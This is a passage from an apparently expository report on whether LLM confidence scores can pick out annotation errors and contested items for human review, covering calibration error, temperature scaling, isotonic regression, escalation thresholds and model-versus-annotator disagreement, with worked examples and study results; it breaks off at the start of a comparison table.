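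Preference training could cause overconfidence in at least two ways. The reward model, which scores answers during training, may give higher scores to confident answers whether or not they are right, so the LLM learns to sound confident. Training may also concentrate probability on the preferred answer and take it away from alternatives that might also be correct. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) describes both explanations and then tests the effect of instruction tuning directly.

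One study compared six open instruction-tuned models with their base versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge. It ran each tuned model twice, once with a plain prompt like the base model's and once in the chat format, which separates the user's messages from the assistant's. This distinguishes the effect of training from that of the format. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of the token probabilities for four of the models.

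| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | Instruction-tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Across all six models, instruction tuning raised the ECE by 0.131 on average and the chat format by another 0.027. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points with tuning and 1.1 with the chat format. These ECEs aren't comparable with the labelling figures above because they cover the probabilities of all four options, not just the one the model chose.

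The experiment is good evidence that instruction tuning worsens the calibration of token probabilities. It can't show that preference training is responsible, because the tuned models went through several kinds of training. Instruction tuning also doesn't fully explain bad verbalized confidence. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the models each option in turn and asked for a percentage, even the base models had ECEs between 0.17 and 0.52. Tuning and the chat format raised these to between 0.41 and 0.71. Three of the four options are wrong, so a model that gives every option a high number does very badly on this test.

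Their second experiment tested whether a model is more confident in an answer that appears to be its own. They showed each model a question with the same answer placed either in the assistant's part of the conversation or in the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Stated percentages averaged 18 points higher when the answer was in the assistant's part. When the models chose from verbal categories, from "very low" to "very high", the difference was 27 points on a 100-point scale.

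All six models showed the effect, but its size varied widely. For stated percentages, it was 35 points in Qwen3 (30B) and only 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 (70B). The expected calibration error (ECE) for stated percentages was also higher in the assistant condition, by 0.18 on average.

A labelling pipeline usually asks the model for its confidence straight after the model's own label, which is the condition that produced the higher scores. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose presenting the answer as the user's instead. In the running example, a second call could show the comment about the brilliant council, say that the user thinks it is hostile, and ask how likely that is to be right. The extra call costs money, and the experiment used factual questions, so a team would need to test the method on its own comments first. If the change lowers every score by the same amount, it improves calibration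 without changing which comments have the lowest scores.

It is less clear why the three Claude models did so well on labelling. Ibrahim and Zaki suggest that developers may now reward accurate self-assessment in training, or that a stronger model has less uncertainty to misjudge. Their results suggest that strength isn't the main reason, because Gemini 3.8 Flash had the best median macro-F1 of all the models but a median ECE of 0.189, almost three times that of Opus 5. The training explanation is plausible, but they couldn't test it without access to the training process.

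### Correcting the scores

The two standard ways to recalibrate scores are temperature scaling and isotonic regression. Both need a sample of items with reference labels.

Temperature scaling stretches or squeezes all the scores with a single number, T. (It has nothing to do with the temperature setting that controls randomness.) It first turns a score c into its logit, the logarithm of the odds, then divides by T and converts the result back:

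logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c))

corrected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−logit(c) / T))

A T above 1 moves every score towards 0.5, which makes an overconfident model less confident, while a T below 1 moves scores away from 0.5. The usual choice of T is the value that makes the reference labels in the sample most probable.

In the running example, the overconfident score was 0.95 for the 800 comments above the threshold, where accuracy was 0.90, and 0.75 for the 200 below it, where accuracy was 0.65. The best-fitting T is about 1.37, which turns 0.95 into 0.90 and 0.75 into 0.69. The ECE falls from 0.06 to about 0.01. It doesn't reach zero because a single T can't correct both groups exactly.

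Temperature scaling never changes the order of the scores, so the AUROC stays at 0.66. The correction matters when the team sets its threshold from costs, as in Chow's rule. For example, with a threshold of 0.80, a correction of T = 2 would lower a score of 0.93 to 0.78, so the pipeline would send the comment to a person instead of accepting the LLM's label.

Temperature scaling also cannot move a score from above 0.5 to below it, whatever the value of T. This rarely matters with two labels, but with many labels a model can be right less than half the time and still give high confidence scores, as Luna did on Indian English. Temperature scaling could lower Luna's scores towards 0.5, but not to its accuracy of 0.43.

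Isotonic regression makes fewer assumptions. It estimates the accuracy at each score from the sample and requires only that a higher score never gets a lower estimate. In the running example, it would replace 0.95 with 0.90 and 0.75 with 0.65, which exactly match the accuracy in the data used to fit it. If a higher score has lower accuracy in the sample, the method merges the neighbouring groups. For example, suppose 24 of 30 comments with a score of 0.80 have a correct label, but only 21 of 30 with a score of 0.90 do. Both groups then get the pooled accuracy, 45/60 = 0.75.

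The merging in isotonic regression can give the same score to comments that the model had ranked differently. Isotonic regression also needs more data than temperature scaling. In the running example, a random sample of 100 comments would include about 20 with scores below the threshold. The estimated accuracy of those 20 would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points, so a true accuracy of 0.65 could easily be estimated as 0.50 or 0.80. Temperature scaling is safer for small samples because it uses all 100 comments to fit one number.

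### Does a correction carry over to another task?

Ibrahim and Zaki tested whether a team that has recalibrated its model for one codebook can reuse the same temperature-scaling correction for the next. They fitted one T per model on their three pilot tasks (stance, implicit hate and the role of a comment in a discussion), then applied it unchanged to the other 15. The last column of the table, calculated with the formula above, gives the original score that becomes 0.80 after correction.

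| Model | T | Median ECE before | Median ECE after | Score that becomes 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.59 | 0.066 | 0.086 | 0.900 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.11 | 0.167 | 0.132 | 0.949 |
| Jev | 2.66 | 0.157 | 0.121 | 0.976 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.76 | 0.233 | 0.127 | 0.995 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.96 | 0.333 | 0.133 | 0.9997 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.41 | 0.312 | 0.060 | above 0.9999 |

The correction lowered the median ECE of 16 of the 19 LLMs. Fable 5.1 stayed the same, and Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 got slightly worse. The models with the worst calibration improved most, and several inexpensive LLMs ended up better calibrated than Jev. For an overconfident model, a correction from other tasks is therefore usually better than no correction.

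However, the low ECEs after the correction overstate how useful the scores are. Scout's temperature turns 0.80 into 0.54 and 0.95 into 0.59, so nearly all its scores fall in a narrow band. Its ECE was low on several tasks because its accuracy happened to be close to that band, including 0.55 on politeness and 0.52 on political ideology. The constant score in the running example had an ECE of zero for much the same reason.

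As the last column shows, a team that corrected Luna's scores and kept its threshold at 0.80 would escalate every comment with a stated confidence of 99 or lower. That may be the right decision for such an unreliable score, but it leaves almost nothing to automate. Lowering the threshold would mean fewer comments to review but a higher expected error rate among the labels the team keeps.

The correction can also do harm on individual tasks, which a median doesn't show. Jev's temperature lowers a score of 0.90 to 0.70. On Indian English, labels with scores of at least 0.90 were right 92% of the time, so the correction makes accurate scores far too low. On the empathy task, labels in the same score range were right only 38% of the time, so the corrected scores are still much too high, and no single temperature could fix both tasks.

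Ibrahim and Zaki recommend checking confidence scores against a small set of reference labels for each new concept before trusting a threshold. The sample should be random and include comments whose LLM labels the pipeline would accept without human review. A team that uses only its reviewed comments learns how accurate the labels are below the threshold, but not above it.

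## Why does a threshold escalate easy cases and keep wrong labels?

Both failures happen because the confidence scores of right and wrong labels overlap. Wherever the team puts the threshold, some right labels fall below it and some wrong ones stay above it. Direct evidence shows that models misread codebooks with high confidence, that their scores cluster on a few round values, and that averages can hide failures on rare labels. Models may also report low confidence on easy items with sensitive or unusual wording, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

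### Right and wrong labels with the same score

In the running example, 47% of the wrong labels have scores below 0.80, compared with 15% of the right ones, so the score separates them to some extent. But right labels are so much more common that 130 of the 200 comments sent to review have the right label.

Suppose the scores in the example take five values:

| Score | Comments | Label right | Label wrong | Share right |
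|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 468 | 32 | 0.936 |
| 0.90 | 200 | 174 | 26 | 0.870 |
| 0.85 | 100 | 78 | 22 | 0.780 |
| 0.75 | 120 | 84 | 36 | 0.700 |
| 0.60 | 80 | 46 | 34 | 0.575 |

The top 500 comments have by far the lowest error rate, but they contain almost as many errors as the bottom 80. Even among the bottom 80, most labels are right.

Better calibration wouldn't stop a threshold from escalating correct labels. If a wrong label costs as much as five reviews, Chow's rule sends a label that is 70% likely to be right to review, and seven in ten such labels will need no correction. Some of these will be on hard comments that the model happened to get right, so a needless escalation isn't always an easy case.

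### Why recalibration doesn't improve the selection

Suppose the team recalibrates by replacing each score with the share of right labels shown in the last column. The new scores are perfectly calibrated on these comments, and their order is the same as before. The next table shows the results at three levels of review.

| Threshold, original scores | Threshold, corrected scores | Reviewed | Errors caught | Needless escalations | Missed errors |
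|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 200 | 70 | 130 | 80 |
| 0.88 | 0.80 | 300 | 92 | 208 | 58 |
| 0.92 | 0.90 | 500 | 118 | 382 | 32 |

If the team keeps its threshold at 0.80, recalibration adds 100 comments to the review queue, because their score drops from 0.85 to 0.78. The reviewers catch 22 more errors and check 78 more right labels. That can look like a benefit of better scores, but the team could have chosen exactly the same 300 comments by raising the original threshold to 0.88. The AUROC is 0.73 for both sets of scores. (The earlier estimate of 0.66 was lower because it treated all comments on the same side of the threshold as tied.)

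Correcting the scores can improve the selection only if it changes the order of the cases. For example, "hostile" labels with a score of 0.90 might be right 70% of the time and "not hostile" labels with the same score 95% of the time. Correcting the scores separately for each label would move the "hostile" cases towards the front of the review queue. The team would need enough reference labels of each kind to estimate the two corrections, which is difficult when one label is rare.

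### One threshold, very different results

Ibrahim and Zaki measured how many items each model labelled with a confidence of at least 0.9, and how many of those labels were right. The table gives medians over their 15 main tasks.

| Model | Items at 0.9 or above | Accuracy among them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.5% | 94.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.9% | 86.2% |
| Jev (decision model) | 37.6% | 81.5% |
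| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.2% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 86.2% | 63.7% |

The two columns are separate medians, so they don't describe any one task, but they give a rough guide. Out of 1,000 items, a pipeline using Luna would keep about 862 labels, and about 313 of those would be wrong. With Opus 5, it would keep only about 36 wrong labels but send 741 items to people. If Opus 5 labelled 65% of the items correctly, as it did on the politeness task, about 430 of those 741 items would be escalated even though their labels were already correct.

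A threshold of 0.9 therefore lets too many errors through with Luna and is probably too strict for Opus 5, unless errors have very serious consequences. Accuracy above the threshold depends on both the model's confidence scores and how good it is at the task. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the best median macro-F1 in the study, which helps explain why three quarters of its labels could be kept at 80% accuracy.

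Ibrahim and Zaki set a target for Jev before running the study. On the median task, labels with a score of at least 0.9 should be right at least 85% of the time and cover at least 15% of items. Jev easily met the coverage target but missed the accuracy target, although the 95% interval for its accuracy (69% to 90%) includes 85%. Only six of the 14 tasks with any labels above the threshold reached 85% accuracy. Accuracy was 97.5% on figurative language and 61.1% on predicting toxic conversations, so a threshold that works for one codebook may be far too low for another.

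### Confident misreadings of the codebook

Jev's worst result was on the task about empathy in peer-support conversations. Jev gave 78% of the items a score of at least 0.9 and was right on 38% of those, about the same as its accuracy on the whole task (37%). By these figures, escalating the other 22% would catch only about 24% of Jev's errors, while escalating the same number of items at random would catch about 22%.

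The 19 LLMs had the same problem. Their stated confidence was far higher than their accuracy, which was between 34% and 39%. Guessing among the three labels would get about a third of the items right.

In a 2024 study, RoBERTa-large, a small and much older language model trained on labelled examples of the task, reached a macro-F1 of 71.6 against the reference labels, while the best of the 19 LLMs reached 31.4. The labels must therefore follow some pattern that a model can learn, rather than being simply unreliable. The LLMs, which were given only a prompt, apparently applied a different definition of empathy with high confidence. It's also possible that the prompt left out rules the annotators had used, or that RoBERTa learned quirks of the data largely unrelated to empathy. A confidence threshold would not have revealed the problem in any of these cases.

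The comment "This council is a pack of thieves" is a small-scale version of this. The model labels it "hostile" despite the codebook's rule on institutions. If 20 of the 32 errors with a score of 0.95 were of this kind, the team would find none of the 20 even if it reviewed half of all the comments. Raising the threshold further would send all 1,000 comments to people. Checking a random sample of the kept labels would take less work, since a reviewer who knows the codebook might recognize the pattern after two or three examples.

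### Round numbers

Because LLMs mostly state confidence in a few round values, a team has only a few useful places to put the threshold. In the five-value example, a team with time for 250 reviews can use the threshold to select 200 comments or 300, but nothing in between. It could take the 200 and add 50 of the next 100 at random, since those 100 all have the same score.

Tied scores also make small details of the threshold rule matter. Escalating scores below 0.90 sends 300 comments to review, while escalating scores of 0.90 or below sends 500, because 200 comments score exactly 0.90. A score with more distinct values, such as a token probability, could break ties and separate some of the 32 errors at 0.95 from the 468 correct labels there, but only if the finer differences were related to accuracy.

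The clustering of confidence scores is well documented. It is harder to say how many errors it causes, because a model that always outputs 0.95 may lack the information to produce a better score.

### Hedging on easy items

The comment "My sister finally beat that bastard cancer" is clearly not hostile under the codebook. A model could label it correctly but with lower confidence because of the swear word. If that happened often, the review queue would fill up with rude but harmless comments. This is a reasonable guess about models trained to be careful with offensive language, but it needs testing.

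However, some evidence suggests that LLMs can be overconfident when the wording is unusual, as they generally were on the Indian English task. Llama 4 Maverick was right on 23% of the items in that task, and its calibration error of 0.71 implies an average confidence of around 94%.

Unusual words also aren't necessarily a sign of error. *The record is part of the task* (2026), a study of text classifiers for maintenance and safety records, found words missing from a standard vocabulary in 38% of the test records from one field filled in by technicians, but in only 21% of the errors it audited there. If a confidence score dropped whenever a record contained such a word, a threshold on that score would have escalated mostly correct labels. These classifiers were not LLMs, though, and LLMs may handle rare words differently.

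A team can use its own reference labels to check for hedging. It would look at the correctly labelled comments and see whether those with swear words score below the threshold more often than those without.

### Rare labels

When one label is much more common than the others, a model's confidence scores can be calibrated on average even if it mislabels every rare case. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 comments are hostile and the model labels every comment "not hostile" with a confidence of 0.95. It is right 95% of the time, so its scores are perfectly calibrated, and they are all above the 0.80 threshold. The pipeline therefore escalates nothing and keeps the wrong label on all 50 hostile comments.

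Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, found a milder form of this in reports of lower-back MRI scans. Their models estimated the probability of each of several spinal conditions, and about 95% of the reference labels were negative. The best-calibrated model had an ECE of 0.01, but nearly all its probabilities were close to zero, so the lowest of the ten bins determined most of that result.

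They therefore proposed a version of ECE that partly evens out the weights. With n_b items in a bin, N items in total and M bins, each bin's weight is

(1 − γ) × n_b / N + γ / M

With γ = 0.3, the same model's calibration error rose from 0.01 to 0.08. The higher figure better reflects how the model does on uncertain and positive cases, but it's a rough estimate. The test set had 540 items, so it probably contained fewer than 30 positives, and some bins must have held very few. Choosing γ is also a matter of judgement.

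In the same study, two versions of a model had almost equal ECEs for verbalized probabilities, 0.26 and 0.27, but performed very differently when they handed uncertain cases to people. Strong and colleagues measured the accuracy of the labels the model kept, averaged over every share of cases it could hand over. The first version scored 0.897 and the second 0.988. Part of the gap exists because the second version was better at the task, with an F1 of 0.88 against 0.61.

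A score of 0.897 is lower than the roughly 0.95 that a model would get by always answering "absent" and handing over cases at random. For rare labels, a team needs to know how many of the rare cases end up with the right label, and overall accuracy above the threshold doesn't show that. The results at the 0.9 threshold don't show it either, because Ibrahim and Zaki give one accuracy figure for all the labels above it rather than one for each label.

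### How many errors have low scores?

The most direct test of an escalation rule is to rank all items by confidence, review a fixed share of the lowest-ranked, and measure the recall of errors, which is the proportion of all errors that the review finds. In the running example, reviewing 20% of the comments finds 70 of the 150 errors, a recall of 47%.

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula that links recall to the error rate among the labels nobody reviews:

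error rate among kept labels = overall error rate × (1 − recall) / (1 − share reviewed)

For the example, this is 0.15 × 0.533 / 0.80 = 0.10, which matches the 80 errors among 800 kept labels. Since recall and the error rate among kept labels can each be calculated from the other, a study that reports an improvement in both has found only one improvement. With these numbers, raising recall by ten percentage points lowers the error rate among kept labels by about 1.9 points.

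Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues (2024) reported an early measurement for LLM labellers in *LLM Confidence Evaluation Measures in Zero-Shot CSS Classification*. They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 (8B) and an older open model, Flan-UL2, on stance, political ideology and the framing of news about gun violence. Flan-UL2 mislabelled 24% of the stance items, and about half of those errors were among the 20% of items where it was least confident. If reviewers had corrected every error in that 20%, about 15% of the remaining labels would still have been wrong. About 60% of the labels they reviewed would have needed correcting, a much higher share than in the running example.

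The score behind that result combined several models. For each model, it took the gap between the log-probabilities of the top two labels, then added up the gaps of the models that chose the same label. The stance result was also one of the best in the study. Farr and colleagues summarized each ranking by the area under the curve of errors found against items reviewed, where a random order gets about 50 out of 100. (A perfect order gets less than 100, because even then the reviewers find the errors one at a time.)

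| Score | Average area, three models and three tasks |
|---|---|
| Combined score from several models | 66.8 |
| Gap between the top two labels, one model | 64.2 |
| Probability of the top label | 57.9 |
| Confidence stated in words | 55.6 |
| Confidence stated as a number | 55.0 |

Numerical confidence was useless for Flan-UL2, with areas under the curve between 46 and 51, but worked fairly well for GPT-4o, with areas between 59 and 66. Even the combined score reached only 54 for Flan-UL2 on ideology. All three models are now old, so the study is useful mainly for its method and as a warning that one curve can be unrepresentative.

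Newer measurements of recall cover different kinds of task. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) ranked translations from Pali by estimated risk. Reviewing the riskiest 20% would catch an estimated 40% of the major errors and 31% of all errors, and reviewing the riskiest 40% would catch 63% of the major errors. Half of the 500 riskiest translations in its sample had no error. The ranking was not a plain confidence score. A panel of LLMs judged the errors and may have missed some that a human expert would see.

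*The record is part of the task* compared two ways of choosing which aviation safety reports to review first. One started with the labels in which a classifier reading the synopsis had the least confidence. The other started with reports that received different labels from different versions of the record. The second method caught more of the synopsis classifier's errors whenever reviewers checked between 1% and 30% of the reports. This is good evidence that low confidence can be a poor guide to errors that another source of information would reveal, but the classifiers were trained for the task, so the result may not carry over to LLM labellers.

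### What a small audit can show

The audit of clinical trial documents mentioned at the start is a test of escalation in a real annotation project. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, GPT-5 received three candidate answers for each piece of information in a trial protocol, one from a human and two from other LLMs. It chose one or wrote its own, explained the choice and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100. Two experts split the 40 answers with the lowest scores between them and upheld 35. Both experts checked the 24 randomly chosen answers and upheld them all.

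The experts found errors in 5 of the 40 escalated answers, so 87.5% of the escalations were needless by their judgement. The sample is small, and the true error rate among such low-confidence answers could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 26%.

The comparison with the random sample is even less certain. All five errors were among the low-confidence answers, as expected if the score works. But this would happen about 9% of the time even if confidence were unrelated to errors, because that group was larger. The team would have needed to check roughly 220 answers in each group to reliably tell an error rate of 12.5% from one of 5%.

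The experts may also have missed some of GPT-5's errors. GPT-5 received the candidates in random order and without their sources, but the description of the expert review mentions no similar precaution. If the experts saw GPT-5's answer and explanation before deciding, they may have been too ready to agree, a bias towards a label already seen that is called anchoring. If they accepted half of the wrong answers, for instance, the five errors they found would mean that about ten of the 40 were wrong, and the random sample could contain errors too.

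Agreement was also easier here than in most labelling tasks, because the answers were free text and an expert could accept several versions as correct. The paper estimates that its process is about as accurate as fully manual double-blind annotation. The audit is too small to establish that, and it measures how often experts upheld the model's answers rather than how often they would have reached the same answers independently.

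## Does low confidence find the cases people disagree about?

A single model's low confidence is at best weakly related to disagreement among human annotators. Disagreement between several models is a better sign that people will disagree, but models can agree on a wrong label.

Counting every model label as right or wrong obscures the difference between two problems. If a model is unsure about "This council is a pack of thieves", a reviewer who knows the codebook's rule on institutions can decide the label. But if three of five careful annotators call "Another triumph for our brilliant council" hostile and two don't, asking a sixth person won't settle the disagreement. The team has to either clarify the codebook or accept that the comment has no single answer.

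### Matching the majority but missing the split

A model can predict the majority label perfectly without indicating how many annotators disagreed with that label. The table shows four comments, each labelled by five annotators, and the probability of "hostile" that two imaginary models assign to each comment.

| Comment | Annotators who chose "hostile" | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
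| 2 | 3 of 5 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 2 of 5 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0 of 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Both models match the majority on all four comments, so they have the same accuracy and F1. But model A has the same confidence on every comment, while model B's probabilities are close to the shares of human annotators who chose each label.

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses two measures that capture this difference. If p is the share of annotators who chose "hostile", the variance of their labels is p(1 − p), which is 0 when they all agree and 0.24 when they split 3–2. The first measure, variance correlation, is the correlation between this variance and the model's own variance across items. Model A's variance is 0.0475 for every comment, so it can't help find the comments that split annotators. The second measure is the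 average distance between the model's probability and p, which is 0.20 for model A and 0.025 for model B.

A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. If the human shares for two comments are 0.4 and 0.5 and the model gives 0.1 and 0.2, the model's variance is correctly higher for the second comment, but it greatly underestimates the disagreement on both.

Better calibration wouldn't necessarily help find disagreement if the reference label is a majority vote. Suppose 60% of suitable annotators would call a comment hostile. A random panel of five will have a "hostile" majority 68% of the time, a panel of 25 about 85% of the time and a panel of 101 about 98% of the time. If a model's only information is the 60% figure, its calibrated confidence in "hostile" is therefore 0.68, 0.85 or 0.98. With a threshold of 0.80, the pipeline would escalate the comment if the reference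 label came from five people but not if it came from 25, though people disagree about it equally in both cases. The calibrated confidence equals the 60% share only when the reference label comes from one randomly chosen annotator.

Calibrated confidence can also be 0.60 on comments where the annotators all agreed, if the model labels four in ten of them wrong.

### Do models disagree about the same texts as people?

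The best evidence that disagreement between models can reveal ambiguity comes from Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They took one yes-or-no concept, such as negative campaigning or moral rhetoric, from each of 14 published political science studies and drew 100 random texts per study. Thirteen LLMs, ranging from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, labelled the texts. The three authors, PhD students trained in political science, also labelled them using the same codebooks. They worked separately and didn't discuss hard cases.

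Some concepts were much harder to label than others. The reported agreement between pairs of coders suggests that all three coders gave the same label to about 98 of the 100 texts on negative campaigning, but to only about 30 of the 100 on emotive rhetoric.

To test whether the texts that are hard for people are also hard for LLMs, Nakamura and colleagues set aside one coder at a time. They called a text clear if the other two coders agreed and ambiguous if they didn't, then compared each LLM with the coder set aside. In the seven studies with higher human agreement, the LLMs agreed with that coder on about 89% of clear texts and 66% of ambiguous ones. In the other seven, the figures were 81% and 65%.

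There are only two labels, so when two coders disagree, the third must agree with one of them, and the third coder's label is always the majority label. The LLMs therefore matched the majority on about two thirds of the texts that divided the coders, compared with half for random guessing.

Some of the "clear" texts also divided the coders, because the coder set aside may have disagreed with the other two. For the higher-agreement studies, a rough correction using average human agreement suggests that LLMs matched the coders on about 93% of the texts where all three agreed. Split texts made up about 19% of the texts in these studies but accounted for slightly more than half of the LLM labels that differed from the majority.

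This supports Nakamura and colleagues' argument that a difference from a human label isn't necessarily a model error. But nearly half of the differences were on texts where three people agreed, and most of those were probably errors. Some of these texts could still be ambiguous, because if one person in five would label a text differently from the rest, three random annotators will still all agree about half the time.

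The models also disagreed more with each other on split texts. The study measures this with Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answer yes. It is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they divide evenly. It averaged 0.075 on unanimous texts and 0.250 on split ones in the higher-agreement studies, and 0.085 and 0.239 in the lower-agreement studies.

Two dissenting models out of 13 would produce an average of roughly 0.250. The same average could also arise if the models divided evenly on about half of the split texts and agreed completely on the rest. The averages therefore show a real relationship, but a team can't use them to estimate how many ambiguous texts it would find this way.

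A pipeline has to work in the opposite direction, using disagreement between models to predict disagreement between people. Nakamura and colleagues tested this more directly in an experiment with 165 crowd workers. For each study, they picked the ten texts with the most agreement between LLMs and the ten with the least. Gini impurity among the workers was 0.14 higher on the texts that divided the LLMs. Comparing the extremes makes the difference look larger than it would across ordinary texts, but the result shows that disagreement between models can predict disagreement among people who had no part in choosing the texts.

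### Is the text ambiguous, or the codebook?

People may disagree because the codebook leaves out a rule. Nakamura and colleagues tested this on a task about whether a text discusses the domestic politics of an adversary. They wrote a codebook with clearer definitions, explicit inclusion and exclusion rules, and guidance for mixed cases. Everyone then relabelled the same texts. Human agreement rose from 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

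The coders may have improved partly because they had written the new rules and seen the texts before. But agreement between humans and most of the recent LLMs also rose, which memory alone can't explain. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse with the new codebook, perhaps because it was too complex for them. Disagreement involving such weak models may have little to do with the text, so Nakamura and colleagues advise dropping any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with each other.

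A similar pattern appears in legal annotation. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three law-trained annotators answered 14 questions about each of 220 US Supreme Court opinions. The five questions on which the annotators agreed most, between 76% and 81%, were also the five on which LLMs agreed most with people. This result helps a team identify difficult questions in its codebook, but it doesn't show which individual opinions are ambiguous.

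The annotators and LLMs in that study could answer "Unknown/Hard to Say" instead of choosing a side. Zheng and colleagues use the term "overconfident disagreement" for cases where an annotator chooses that option and the LLM picks a side. A labelling pipeline could include such an option too, because if the only labels are "hostile" and "not hostile", the model's output can't show that the codebook doesn't settle the question.

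### Does one model's confidence track human disagreement?

The most direct test of confidence scores is in an appendix to Ibrahim and Zaki's study. For the politeness task, they had scores from five annotators, from 1 to 25, for each of 498 requests. They correlated the standard deviation of the five scores with the confidence of six models. If models were less confident about requests that divided people, the correlation would be negative.

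All six correlations between confidence and the spread of the annotators' scores were slightly positive, between 0.03 and 0.14. Claude Opus 5 had the highest, so it was, if anything, a little more confident when the scores were further apart. Only the correlations for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 were statistically significant.

However, the spread of politeness scores imperfectly measures disagreement about a label. Scores of 14, 17, 20, 23 and 25 are far apart but all on the polite side of the scale, while scores of 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15 are close together but fall on both sides. This may be why accuracy was also unrelated to the spread, with correlations of −0.01 for Jev and −0.03 for Opus 5. The test is good evidence that confidence doesn't track the spread of scores on this task, but weaker evidence that confidence can't be used to find requests with contested labels.

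In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sampled 2,000 Reddit comments that three to five people had each labelled with one or more of 28 categories (27 emotions and "neutral"). Four LLMs, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, then labelled every comment 40 times, at temperatures from 0 to 1. For each comment, the study compared the entropy of the human labels with the entropy of the model's labels. It also used a second set of texts, which people had rated for emotional tone, and collected 640,000 LLM responses in total.

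The rank correlations between human and model entropy were between 0.20 and 0.24, so the model's uncertainty accounts for only about 5% (the correlation squared) of the variation in how the comments rank by human disagreement. The correlations may be low partly because three to five annotators give a noisy estimate of disagreement. But RoBERTa, the small classifier mentioned earlier, reached 0.47 after training on labels from the same dataset, so a closer match is possible. Its advantage may be somewhat inflated, because the sample seems to come from the whole dataset, including its training comments.

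Repeating the question didn't always add much. GPT-5.4-mini's correlation was 0.216 at temperature 0, where repeated answers should be nearly identical, and 0.209 at temperature 1. Its entropy at temperature 0 must have come mostly from answers that listed several emotions. More variation did help Qwen3-8B, whose correlation rose from 0.114 to 0.210.

The LLMs' labels also differed from the human labels on comments where all the annotators agreed. Inoshita and colleagues measured the difference on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). On these comments, the LLMs averaged between 0.31 and 0.56, and RoBERTa averaged 0.10. Much of the mismatch is therefore ordinary error rather than a failure to detect ambiguity.

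The results also varied by emotion. The correlation between the share of annotators who chose gratitude and the share of model answers that did ranged from 0.63 to 0.76 across models. For realization, it ranged from 0.06 to 0.18. People often express gratitude with words such as "thanks", while recognizing realization depends more on context.

### Asking the model to predict disagreement

A team can ask the model what share of annotators would call a comment hostile, instead of using its confidence as an indirect sign of ambiguity. Ni and colleagues tested this on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot responses. Their 60 setups differed in model size, reasoning method and whether the prompt included examples. In half of them, the model stated the share directly. In the other half, it predicted the most likely human label ten times, and the share of "yes" answers was the estimate.

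Stating the share gave a better variance correlation in 95% of the comparisons but predicted the majority label better in only 28%. A team might therefore do best to ask for the label and the likely split in separate questions, although these figures don't show how much better either method was.

Ni and colleagues also tested models on up to 200 contested items per dataset, where at least a third of the annotators disagreed with the majority. With five annotators, that means a 3–2 split, like the one over the comment about the brilliant council. The study compared reasoning models, which are trained on problems with checkable answers, with ordinary chat models of the same size. On these items, the reasoning models came closer to the share of annotators who chose each label in only 18% of the comparisons.

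Reasoning doesn't always hurt. On randomly chosen items, the reasoning models came closer to the human shares in 62% of the comparisons, and the difference in variance correlation wasn't statistically significant. Asking ordinary chat models to reason step by step also usually improved their estimates on contested items. One explanation is that training on problems with one right answer teaches a model to settle on a single answer, even when people would disagree. The reasoning models were from the older DeepSeek-R1 family, so newer ones may behave differently.

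### Confidence in labels that nobody chose

In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion about single models. They tested four small open models (1 to 8 billion parameters) on four datasets about hate speech, offensiveness, violence and unacceptable comments, and concluded that the models' uncertainty increases with disagreement among annotators.

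But their uncertainty score compares the model's prediction with each annotator's label, so it can rise even when the model's confidence doesn't change. Suppose the score is 1 minus the probability the model gives to an annotator's label, which is a common choice. If the model gives "hostile" a probability of 0.95 and all five annotators choose "hostile", the average score is 0.05. If two of them choose "not hostile", the average is 0.41, although the model is just as confident. A pipeline can't use such a score to decide what to escalate, because calculating the score requires the human labels.

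The detailed results are also hard to reconcile with the conclusion. Lai and colleagues report some negative correlations between the uncertainty score and the share of annotators outside the majority, which would mean uncertainty falls as disagreement rises. Those correlations cover only "ghost predictions", cases where the model chose a label that no annotator chose.

The larger models were more confident in their ghost predictions than the smaller ones were. If that holds for the models teams actually use, some of the labels furthest from human judgement would score above the confidence threshold. But a ghost prediction isn't always a bad label. If one person in ten would choose it, there is a 53% chance that nobody on a panel of six would, and a 3% chance that nobody on a panel of 32 would. This may help explain why ghost predictions were rarer in the dataset with about 32 annotators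 per item than in the others, which had about six.

### Are these findings in conflict?

Mostly not, because the studies measure different things. The table compares four of them.

| Study | Signal from the models | Human disagreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
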